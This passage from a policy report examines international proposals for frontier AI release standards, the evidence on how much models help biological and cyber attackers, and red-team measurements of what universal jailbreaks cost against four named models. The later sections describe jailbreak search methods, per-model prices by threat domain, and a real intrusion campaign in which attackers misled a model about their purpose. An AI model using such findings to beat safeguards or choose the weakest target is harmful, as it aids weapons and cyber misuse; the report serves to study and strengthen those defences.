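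An AI industry body would bind only its members, and the harshest penalty it could impose by itself would be expulsion. Expulsion would hurt if insurers, cloud providers or large customers refused to deal with a developer that had failed the tests. Without that pressure, a company that found the standard inconvenient could leave. The largest developers would probably also pay for the body and supply most of its experts, so smaller companies would have reason to suspect that the tests favored their biggest rivals. Giving seats to outside scientists and governments would reduce that danger but slow the body down somewhat.

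Governments already cooperate on the technical part of the work. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of their AI testing institutes. The founding members included Britain and the United States but not China. Now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it has run joint tests to find out why institutes sometimes get different results from the same model. Any international standard needs this work, because countries that can't agree on how well a model performs can't agree on whether it has crossed a threshold. The network has no power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

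### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and secured a declaration called the Paris Call. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency described it as the first declaration to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response. That claim is generous, because sixteen companies had made safety promises in Seoul in 2024, but in Paris governments and companies signed the same text.

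The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government on Government.nl, begins with a commitment to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It should have shared technical standards and focus particularly on loss of control and on dangerous misuse "in the cyber and CBRN domains" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The declaration sets no deadline for the framework and doesn't assign anyone to write it. It recognises a role for the network of testing institutes in making results comparable and available to developing countries.

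The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarks and the results of stress tests. Outsiders could then compare different companies' models, which is often impossible today. Publishing findings will probably work better for cyber than for biology. A detailed account of how a model found a software flaw does little harm once software makers have fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix. An account of how a model helped with a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, so the most important biological findings are likely to remain private.

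The strongest language is a promise of "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, with national oversight and independent evaluation. The standards are those that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, so the promise requires only what each country's rules require. In the European Union, it supports a law that companies must already obey. In the United States, where Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are based, the federal government offers a voluntary cyber review and no equivalent for biology.

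Developers also promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to support testing by qualified outsiders. But the testing must be "appropriate" and consistent with existing practices and arrangements, which a company could read as permission to carry on as before.

The signatories also commit to having ways of shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models. The declaration acknowledges the risk from people removing safeguards on those copies and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open release, but it doesn't propose how. Black Forest Labs and Mistral AI, which publish model weights, and Hugging Face, which hosts them, all signed, and they would probably not have accepted anything much stronger.

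The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. Biological incidents are covered only by the phrase "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The wording may reflect recent experience, since AI agents have broken into real computer systems this year and nobody has reported a biological attack that depended on AI. But early warning is worth more for biology, because the defences take much longer to put in place. If a chatbot company noticed several users working towards the same pathogen and warned health authorities, it would give them months to prepare that they could not otherwise get.

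Governments promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they recognise the need for laws that make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

### Who signed in Paris and who did not

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The list grew within a day, and the Dutch version of 10 November added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Britain signed this time, although it had joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement from an earlier Paris summit in February 2025.

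Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is only on the Canadian one. Canada also listed civil-society supporters, including LawZero, the safety organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded. The texts also differ slightly. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the word is missing from Canada's version.

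The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI did, so the Call covers perhaps half of the frontier developers in the United States and none in China.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are correct. The declaration has no capability threshold and no rule against releasing a model that exceeds one, so in that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which it cites. It also contains no penalty, and BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce it. Its main contribution would be the common evaluation framework, if the signatories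 write one. A government could then require the shared tests under its own law, and other signatories would already agree on what the results mean.

### An institution linked to the United Nations

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a broader appeal to all UN members, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, as did the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and Spain.

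The appeal calls on companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its most ambitious request is for UN members to consider creating a global body. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, this body would write common standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the appeal.

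*Verification* means checking that states and companies do what they have promised. Whether rivals could do this without exposing their secrets is a difficult question. Convening states is easier to picture, because the World Health Organization (WHO) already does something like it. When a dangerous outbreak appears, the WHO's director-general calls a committee of experts and can declare an international emergency. The declaration gets governments' attention and comes with recommendations, but governments don't have to follow them.

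An AI equivalent would have to act quickly. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. An institution that relied on that warning would have had to check the finding, call a meeting and agree on advice in that time. It would also need to know whose threshold to apply, since the companies' thresholds differ.

The best argument for a UN institution is that an engineered epidemic would harm people everywhere, and most of them live in countries with no frontier developer and no say over existing ones. A global body could give those countries access to evaluations and a place to raise objections. It is also the only one of the four models that could in principle include both the United States and China as full members.

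A world body is still only an idea. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the UN appeal binds nobody, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not among the original signatories. Britain, France and Japan later signed the Paris Call, while Germany, which had supported the UN appeal, was not on the Paris lists. Some governments evidently find a joint evaluation framework easier to accept than a new international institution, though a government may also not have signed because it was still considering the text.

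In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries share in the technology. That gives governments that worry more about falling behind than about misuse a reason to join, which a body concerned only with testing would not. A release standard would need much more, including agreed tests, access to unreleased models and a response when a model fails a test. Other governments would also want to know how far a body based in Shanghai could act against a Chinese developer.

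### Washington's case against global rules

The Trump administration objects to international regulation in principle, not only to particular drafts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He said good outcomes depend on free citizens and cooperation between sovereign nations, and that bureaucratic management would get in the way. Vice President JD Vance had argued in Paris that February that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Executive Order 14409 attributes the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

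The administration also sees that lead as a source of security, because if American companies build the best models, American agencies and businesses get the best defences first. On this view, a global body that slowed those companies would help any rival that ignored its rules, and members hostile to the United States could use its procedures to delay American products or learn about them.

The concern about compliance is serious because inspectors can count missiles but cannot easily tell what a company is training in a data centre, so honest states could bear most of the burden. The argument from sovereignty is less convincing for biology, because a pathogen made with help from a badly protected foreign model can reach the United States whether or not Washington accepts global rules.

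The objection also allows a good deal of cooperation. The United States helped found the network of testing institutes and has begun talks with China about the most powerful models. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system. A shared technical standard that each country applied under its own law would be compatible with most of what the administration has said, but a UN agency with the power to delay an American release would not be.

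### The models compared

The table leaves out an industry standards body, whose coverage would depend on the rules its members adopted.

| Model | Scope | Legal force | Biological coverage | Cyber coverage | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National review: Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Models the NSA director designates | Voluntary, with no penalty for staying out | None in the order | Classified test of cyber abilities | Reportedly left out |
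| Binding law: EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk on the European market | Binding; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Named risk in the code of practice | Named risk in the code of practice | Included if the model poses systemic risk |
| Binding law: California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on the largest | Binding; up to $1 million per violation | Expert-level help with a weapon | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Included |
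| Coalition: Paris Call | Governments and companies that signed | Political promise, with no penalty | Focus of the planned common evaluations | Focus of the planned evaluations and of incident sharing | Acknowledges the risk of removed safeguards but sets no rule |
| UN-linked institution: September leaders' call | Addressed to all UN members and AI companies | Appeal only | No specific test or threshold | No specific test or threshold | No separate demand |

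## How much current models help biological and cyber attackers

Anyone who sets a release standard has to judge how much a model would help an attacker. The evidence comes from question benchmarks, controlled trials with people, and real incidents. It is much stronger for cyber attacks than for biological ones.

### Benchmarks, trials and incidents

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for a model. Testers can run it on a new model within hours and compare the score with those of older models or human experts. A model with a low score is unlikely to help anyone much, but a high score doesn't show whether a novice would ask the right questions, notice a wrong answer or manage the physical work. Low scores in biology are now rare. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for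 METR (2026) by a researcher who helped run the largest laboratory trial so far.

A controlled trial measures uplift directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model and comparing how many succeed. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, says such trials are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves. Four new frontier models came out during the trial described in the METR post, so its results were about older models by the time they were published.

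Real incidents show what attackers do against real targets, when they have to find their own equipment and risk prison. But incidents have no control group, so if police find a chatbot's advice on a criminal's laptop, they don't know whether he would have managed without it. Investigators also see only detected attacks, and a person who runs an open-weight model on their own machine leaves no record with the developer. Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that several years without one reveal very little about the risk.

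### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do this kind of biology in a real laboratory. Most earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were brief. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

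A random draw gave 77 participants access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use a model before the draw.

The participants then worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks covered the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus was a harmless type that researchers use for gene therapy. The middle three tasks were the core ones: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the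 samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence, actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell growing, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

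On the main measure, one fewer person succeeded in the group with AI models. That group did better at growing cells, where they also succeeded about six days sooner. That difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants and met it among those who attended nearly every session. The second comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who gave up, and access to a model may have affected who gave up.

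Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress by dividing the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, the share of participants who reached that point was larger in the group with AI models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend but states that the main result was not statistically significant.

### What the trial can and cannot rule out

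Only nine people completed the core sequence, so chance has a large influence on the result. The completion rate with AI models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters to models more than doubling them.

To get a more precise answer, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 novices in 100 could do a task with the internet alone, about 14 could do it with an AI model, though any number from 7 to 26 would fit the data. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than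 a result from the original plan.

The estimate is too imprecise to show whether models helped. Its interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence.

The trial does provide decent evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, for people like the participants using mid-2025 models. According to METR, the result surprised most specialists and led several to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

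The trial's implications for a real attacker are less clear. Participants already had the laboratory, the equipment and most of the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. These differences make a real attack harder, with or without AI. But a determined attacker might spend years on the project and learn to use a model well. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

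### Why the novices failed

Many people took the result as a sign that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalysed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and suggests that bad advice was also a large part of the problem. The team came from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, an American research institute.

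They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set before assembling them. Choosing them requires only reading and analysis, so a good model should be able to help. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people succeeded, so on that basis the success rate for the practical step was 41 percent. The original data had put it at 21 percent by counting all 56 people who had requested the right pieces, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

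The true figure for an average novice may be lower, since the 29 who got the analysis right may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, wrong advice is a barrier that better models can remove. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find a larger effect, though nobody has yet published a laboratory trial with these models.

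The newest trial of any kind is much smaller. Reflection, a US developer, had people plan biological work with and without its open-weight model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports no material uplift, but the participants did no laboratory work and the company was testing its own product, so the result adds little to the existing evidence.

### Help on paper and help at the bench

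Models now help much more than earlier ones did with biology that people can do at a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices attempted eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In an earlier study of 100 people planning a biological threat on paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave no significant advantage. A RAND exercise with models from the same period had a similar result. The studies used different tasks, so the difference in their results is only a rough sign of progress.

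Models can also do some of this computer work without a person. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three kinds of task that need both biology and programming, such as writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three follow-up experiments, a robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions from one of OpenAI's smaller models. Access to a robot would weaken the argument from practical skill, at least for the steps the robot can perform, because its user does not need dexterity.

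Research also requires deciding what to do when an experiment gives an unexpected result. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 such decisions from real laboratory records. The agents saw what the scientists had known at the time and had to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 percent of the criteria, and the other three scored between 18 and 30 percent. The agents often improved after a one-sentence hint, which suggests that they had the knowledge but failed to apply it. Such a hint could come from an experienced biologist but usually not from a novice. The test is small, covers only drug discovery and genomics, and comes from Gamow Labs, a company that works on AI for biology.

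Ordinary scientists report something similar. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

The US government has begun to build its own tests. CAISSI, its AI testing centre, and the company Scale AI created DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that have both legitimate and harmful uses. Experts with doctorates reviewed the questions. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored about 67 percent (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

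DualChem measures how often models answer chemistry questions correctly. Scale describes it partly as a way to study how much help a novice could get, but no novices took part, so the score doesn't show what anyone could do with the answers. A chemist who can spot errors might find a model useful even if it is right only half the time, while a beginner who can't spot them might be put in danger. The questions are private, so developers can't train on them, which is a clear strength when comparing models.

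*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, a July 2026 paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, makes the more alarming claim that leading models produced biological designs with dangerous properties once someone had bypassed their safeguards. Most of the evidence for those properties comes from computer predictions. The abstract also describes laboratory confirmation of selected designs, but the introduction describes a case study in which the team did not carry out the synthesis, for safety reasons. Until the Shanghai laboratory explains this difference, the paper is better evidence about safeguards than about what an attacker could make.

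### What developers report about stronger attackers

The Hong trial tested novices, but the first people AI makes dangerous may already have some training. Trained people can ask precise questions and catch mistakes, and a team can divide the work. Chan and colleagues expect models mainly to help experts work faster and solve problems, rather than to give them basic competence. Even a small improvement could matter for a group with good facilities, because the group can act on it.

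Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups fits this pattern, and it is consistent with the weak result among novices a year earlier. A well-resourced group already has laboratories and skilled staff, so good advice could remove one of the few obstacles it still faces. A novice faces many obstacles, so removing one may make little difference.

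The finding is a company's judgement of its own model, based on tests that outsiders can't fully inspect. Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of a product it wants to release, although a reputation for powerful models may attract customers. Its tests of experts have mostly involved written work rather than laboratory work. For Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet. That is a large improvement, but none of their plans was fully workable, and nobody has published a trial of how much models help experts in the laboratory.

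### The sceptics' case and the reply

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to building a biological weapon. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University points out that since the 1980s people have predicted that each new technology, including gene editing and DNA synthesis, would make such weapons easier to build. Her main evidence is the history of biological weapons programmes, which she studies.

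When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan, the staff received detailed instructions and samples, but they could not make the weapon until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Production took five years, partly because the process had to change to suit local conditions and equipment. A few amateurs with a chatbot should have much more trouble than these trained staff, who had full instructions and the support of a state.

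Tacit knowledge is also spread across a team, so no single person can pass all of it on. After producing an agent, an attacker still has to keep it stable, make enough of it and find a way to spread it, and each stage needs different skills. Contamination sometimes ruined work in both the American and Soviet programmes. A covert group must also hide from the police, which makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would therefore put more effort into export controls and inspections, which disrupt a programme's supplies and organisation.

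The danger is also smaller because very few people want to cause an epidemic, and most of those who want to kill choose a weapon they know how to use. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to use biological agents in the early 1990s. Those attempts failed, and the cult killed people with a nerve agent instead.

SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues, in one reply from people who worry more about AI, that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their expertise into words. The Hong trial gives this some support, because more than half of the novices with only the internet learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on practical teaching. But the result also shows that a determined novice can learn part of the work without AI, so a model adds a smaller share of the risk.

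The Soviet comparison is weaker for a contagious disease. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so attacking a large area requires a great deal of it. A contagious virus multiplies after the first infections, so the attacker would not need a factory. Most of the other stages would still be difficult, and choosing an agent that would spread well is also a hard scientific problem.

The argument from intent is a good reason to think an attack is unlikely in any one year, but it is less reassuring about how bad an attack could be. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, and an attack would need only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 groups make a serious attempt over the next 20 years, each with a 1 percent chance of success without AI. The chance of at least one success is about 18 percent. A model that multiplied each group's chance by 1.4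 would raise that to about 25 percent, and one that multiplied it by 5 would raise it to about 64 percent. Whether uplift is nearer to 1.4 or 5 therefore matters a great deal, even if attackers are rare.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about lone amateurs using 2025 models. Their argument is weaker for trained groups, which already have much of the skill that a model can't provide, and it may weaken for everyone as models make fewer mistakes.

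### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Testing is easier in cyber than in biology because researchers can have a model attack a practice network, called a *cyber range*, and don't have to guess what a person would do with its advice.

UK AISI tests models on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from exploring it to gaining full control, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance, but the improvement over earlier models is clear because none of them had ever finished.

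UK AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. At the end of 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, its estimate was between four and five months, and the newest models were ahead of that trend. Doubling every four and a half months makes the tasks more than six times as long in a year, compared with nearly three times at the earlier rate. Such trends can change quickly in either direction, and they depend on which tasks the testers include.

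A practice network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one. UK AISI's range had no security staff looking for intruders and no software to cut off a suspicious machine. Models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so they did not need to avoid detection. The designers had also made sure that a route to the end existed, whereas a real network may not have one, and an intruder can waste days looking. Because of these differences, UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside.

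That limit offers only some reassurance, because many real organisations are small and weakly defended. A better cyber range would include active defenders and score a model on avoiding detection as well as reaching its goal. Such tests would show which organisations are now at risk and how much a given defence helps.

### Attacks on real targets

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on foreign organisations. The group tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. It gave Claude a false account of the work's purpose. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. China denied involvement.

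The case is strong evidence that a model can do most of the work in a real intrusion, but weaker evidence of uplift, because state hackers could already break into companies and mainly gained speed and scale. People also had to check the model's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The account comes from Anthropic alone, and some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for others to confirm it.

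Criminals with fewer resources have also benefited. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment, work that would normally take a team. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The targets had weak passwords and lacked basic protections. The attacker usually gave up on better-defended systems and moved to easier ones.

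Amazon's case matches the cyber range results quite well. AI let an attacker of modest ability reach many weak targets quickly, but did not get them past good defences. There is no proof of what the attacker could have done without AI, since trying weak passwords is an old technique, but the number of victims makes a sizeable effect likely.

Defences that stop a weak attacker may not stop a stronger model. The July break-in at Hugging Face, a technology company with professional engineers, shows that the abilities also work outside practice networks, although it wasn't misuse. None of the misuse cases above involved lasting damage to a power grid or water supply, so there is still little evidence about how much models would help with the most destructive cyber attacks.

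### A trial that would narrow the biological dispute

Simulations and real cyberattacks both show that models help attackers, and the remaining questions are mostly about which targets are in danger. In biology, the evidence that models help substantially comes almost entirely from work on paper or at a computer. A new laboratory trial could provide much of the missing evidence if it differed from the last one in three ways.

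A new study would have to use current models as a capable attacker would, with tools such as web search and DNA analysis software. Participants would need more than four hours of training. Otherwise a weak result could again mean either that the models are unhelpful or that the participants didn't know how to use them.

A future trial would also need many more successes to compare. If 6.6 percent of novices finish with the internet alone, detecting a doubling with reasonable confidence takes roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in the last trial. A trial of people with some laboratory training would need fewer participants. If 30 percent of them could finish unaided, about 40 in each group would be enough. They also resemble the attackers many specialists worry about most. A third set of participants could work in small teams, although a METR author warns that trials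 of expert teams will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

Sceptics and people who fear AI's effect on biology should both say in advance what results would change their minds. As a starting point, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found fivefold uplift. Sceptics would find it hard to dismiss an effect of that size among trained participants. If the top of the interval for uplift were below 1.5, those who fear AI's effect would have to explain why models with strong benchmark scores were making so little difference in practice.

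The trial should use harmless organisms, as the last one did, and independent experts should review which details are safe to publish. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The last trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, but its $1.9 million cost was less than that of one leading biology benchmark. The METR author proposes a permanent team that would repeat the trial about every six months and use the results to check whether cheaper benchmarks still predict what people can do. A laboratory trial can't measure how many people want to attack or whether they could obtain the materials unnoticed, so some of the dispute would remain. Police records and test orders to DNA suppliers are better evidence on those points.

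## Whether the safeguards on released models hold

A release standard can provide no more protection than the safeguards it certifies, so testers need to measure how hard those safeguards are to beat. One measure is the share of attacks that get through. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Anthropic's classifiers cut that share from 86 percent to 4.4 percent in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. That is a large improvement, but an attacker needs only one effective prompt, so the 440 that still got through remain a risk.

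### What a universal jailbreak costs

Testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the *AI Security Leaderboard*, counts a jailbreak as universal if it gets usable answers to at least 75 percent of the dangerous requests in a domain. Someone planning a serious attack has many questions to ask, and if a jailbreak worked on only one of them, they would have to find another for the next. A universal jailbreak can be reused and shared with other people.

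The cost of finding a jailbreak is a useful measure of a safeguard's strength because it reflects both how rare working attacks are and how much each attempt costs, and it can be compared with an attacker's budget. A count of jailbreaks is less informative, since a hundred of them may be small variations on one idea.

A search that finds no working attack gives only a lower bound on how hard the safeguards are to break. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work, so an attacker should expect to need at least 333 tries. FAR.AI uses the same reasoning to turn a failed search into a minimum price. That minimum depends on how many attacks the testers tried, so a team that saw 10,000 fail could report a price about ten times as high for the same model. The bound also applies only to the kinds of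 attack in the search, and a cleverer kind might be much cheaper.

### Four companies and five dangers

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. All four run on their developers' servers. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

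The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The team first tested each attack on eight dangerous requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 new requests, and they tested the attacks that passed that round on the domain's full set of 72. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be more powerful but need more resources to run.

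The random search produced these estimates of what an attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
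| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives lower prices per universal jailbreak than the table does, including $58 for Grok 4.5 overall and $24 for its cyber safeguards. Those figures are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on the search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The table's estimates better reflect the costs of a real attacker, who can stop after the first success but has to pay to confirm that it works reliably. The table's estimates also account for near-duplicate jailbreaks. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by the average, but the strongest of the four domains where it failed by the table's estimates.

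The dollar figures also depend on the attacker's efficiency. An attacker who skipped the quick first screen would pay $719 instead of $102 for a chemical jailbreak of Grok, and about $6,200 instead of $581 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini. The order of the models barely changes under different assumptions, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices. The security company F5 (2026), using its own test, also put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its August ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

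An attacker's skill makes a large difference against models with weak safeguards. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, while 385 of the expert's 500 attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 were for Gemini. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are for the models available in July, and all four companies have released newer ones since.

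### Why biology held

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. (The launch post says $58 bought help from Grok in every domain, which conflicts with the full report.) A likely reason is that developers put more effort into biological safeguards. When FAR.AI sent the dangerous requests without any jailbreak, the companies' outer filters blocked at least 80 percent of the biological ones before the model began to answer. Google's and SpaceXAI's filters blocked none of the cyber ones at that stage. Other defences can also work, since GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every chemical attack although its outer filter stopped few chemical requests.

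Grok's history suggests that a company can fix such a weakness. The expert's attacks on Grok 4.3 included ten universal biological jailbreaks, and all ten worked less well on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3, or did worse.

The biological result still needs some caution because the automated judges that decided whether each answer was harmful missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks in a sample that FAR.AI's staff checked by hand. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would register as 67 percent and fall short of the 75 percent mark. The ten results for Grok 4.3 show that the method can detect biological jailbreaks, but it may have missed others. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for developers and governments, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. Its tests showed that safeguards against chemical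 and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public tests itself and keeps full editorial control of the findings.

### The weakest model sets the price

An attacker seeking help with a chemical weapon from Claude Fable 5 could expect to spend at least $14,200, perhaps without ever succeeding. With Grok 4.5, the expected cost would be $102.

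If Anthropic made its safeguards ten times as hard to beat, an attacker could still beat Grok's for $102. If SpaceXAI brought Grok up to Anthropic's level, the attacker could beat Gemini's for $307. The lowest cost would rise to $14,200 only if both Grok and Gemini improved. As long as attackers can choose among models, one company's strong safeguards protect its own product but do little to protect the public. A published ranking shows attackers which model to try first, but they could quickly find out by testing the four chatbots themselves.

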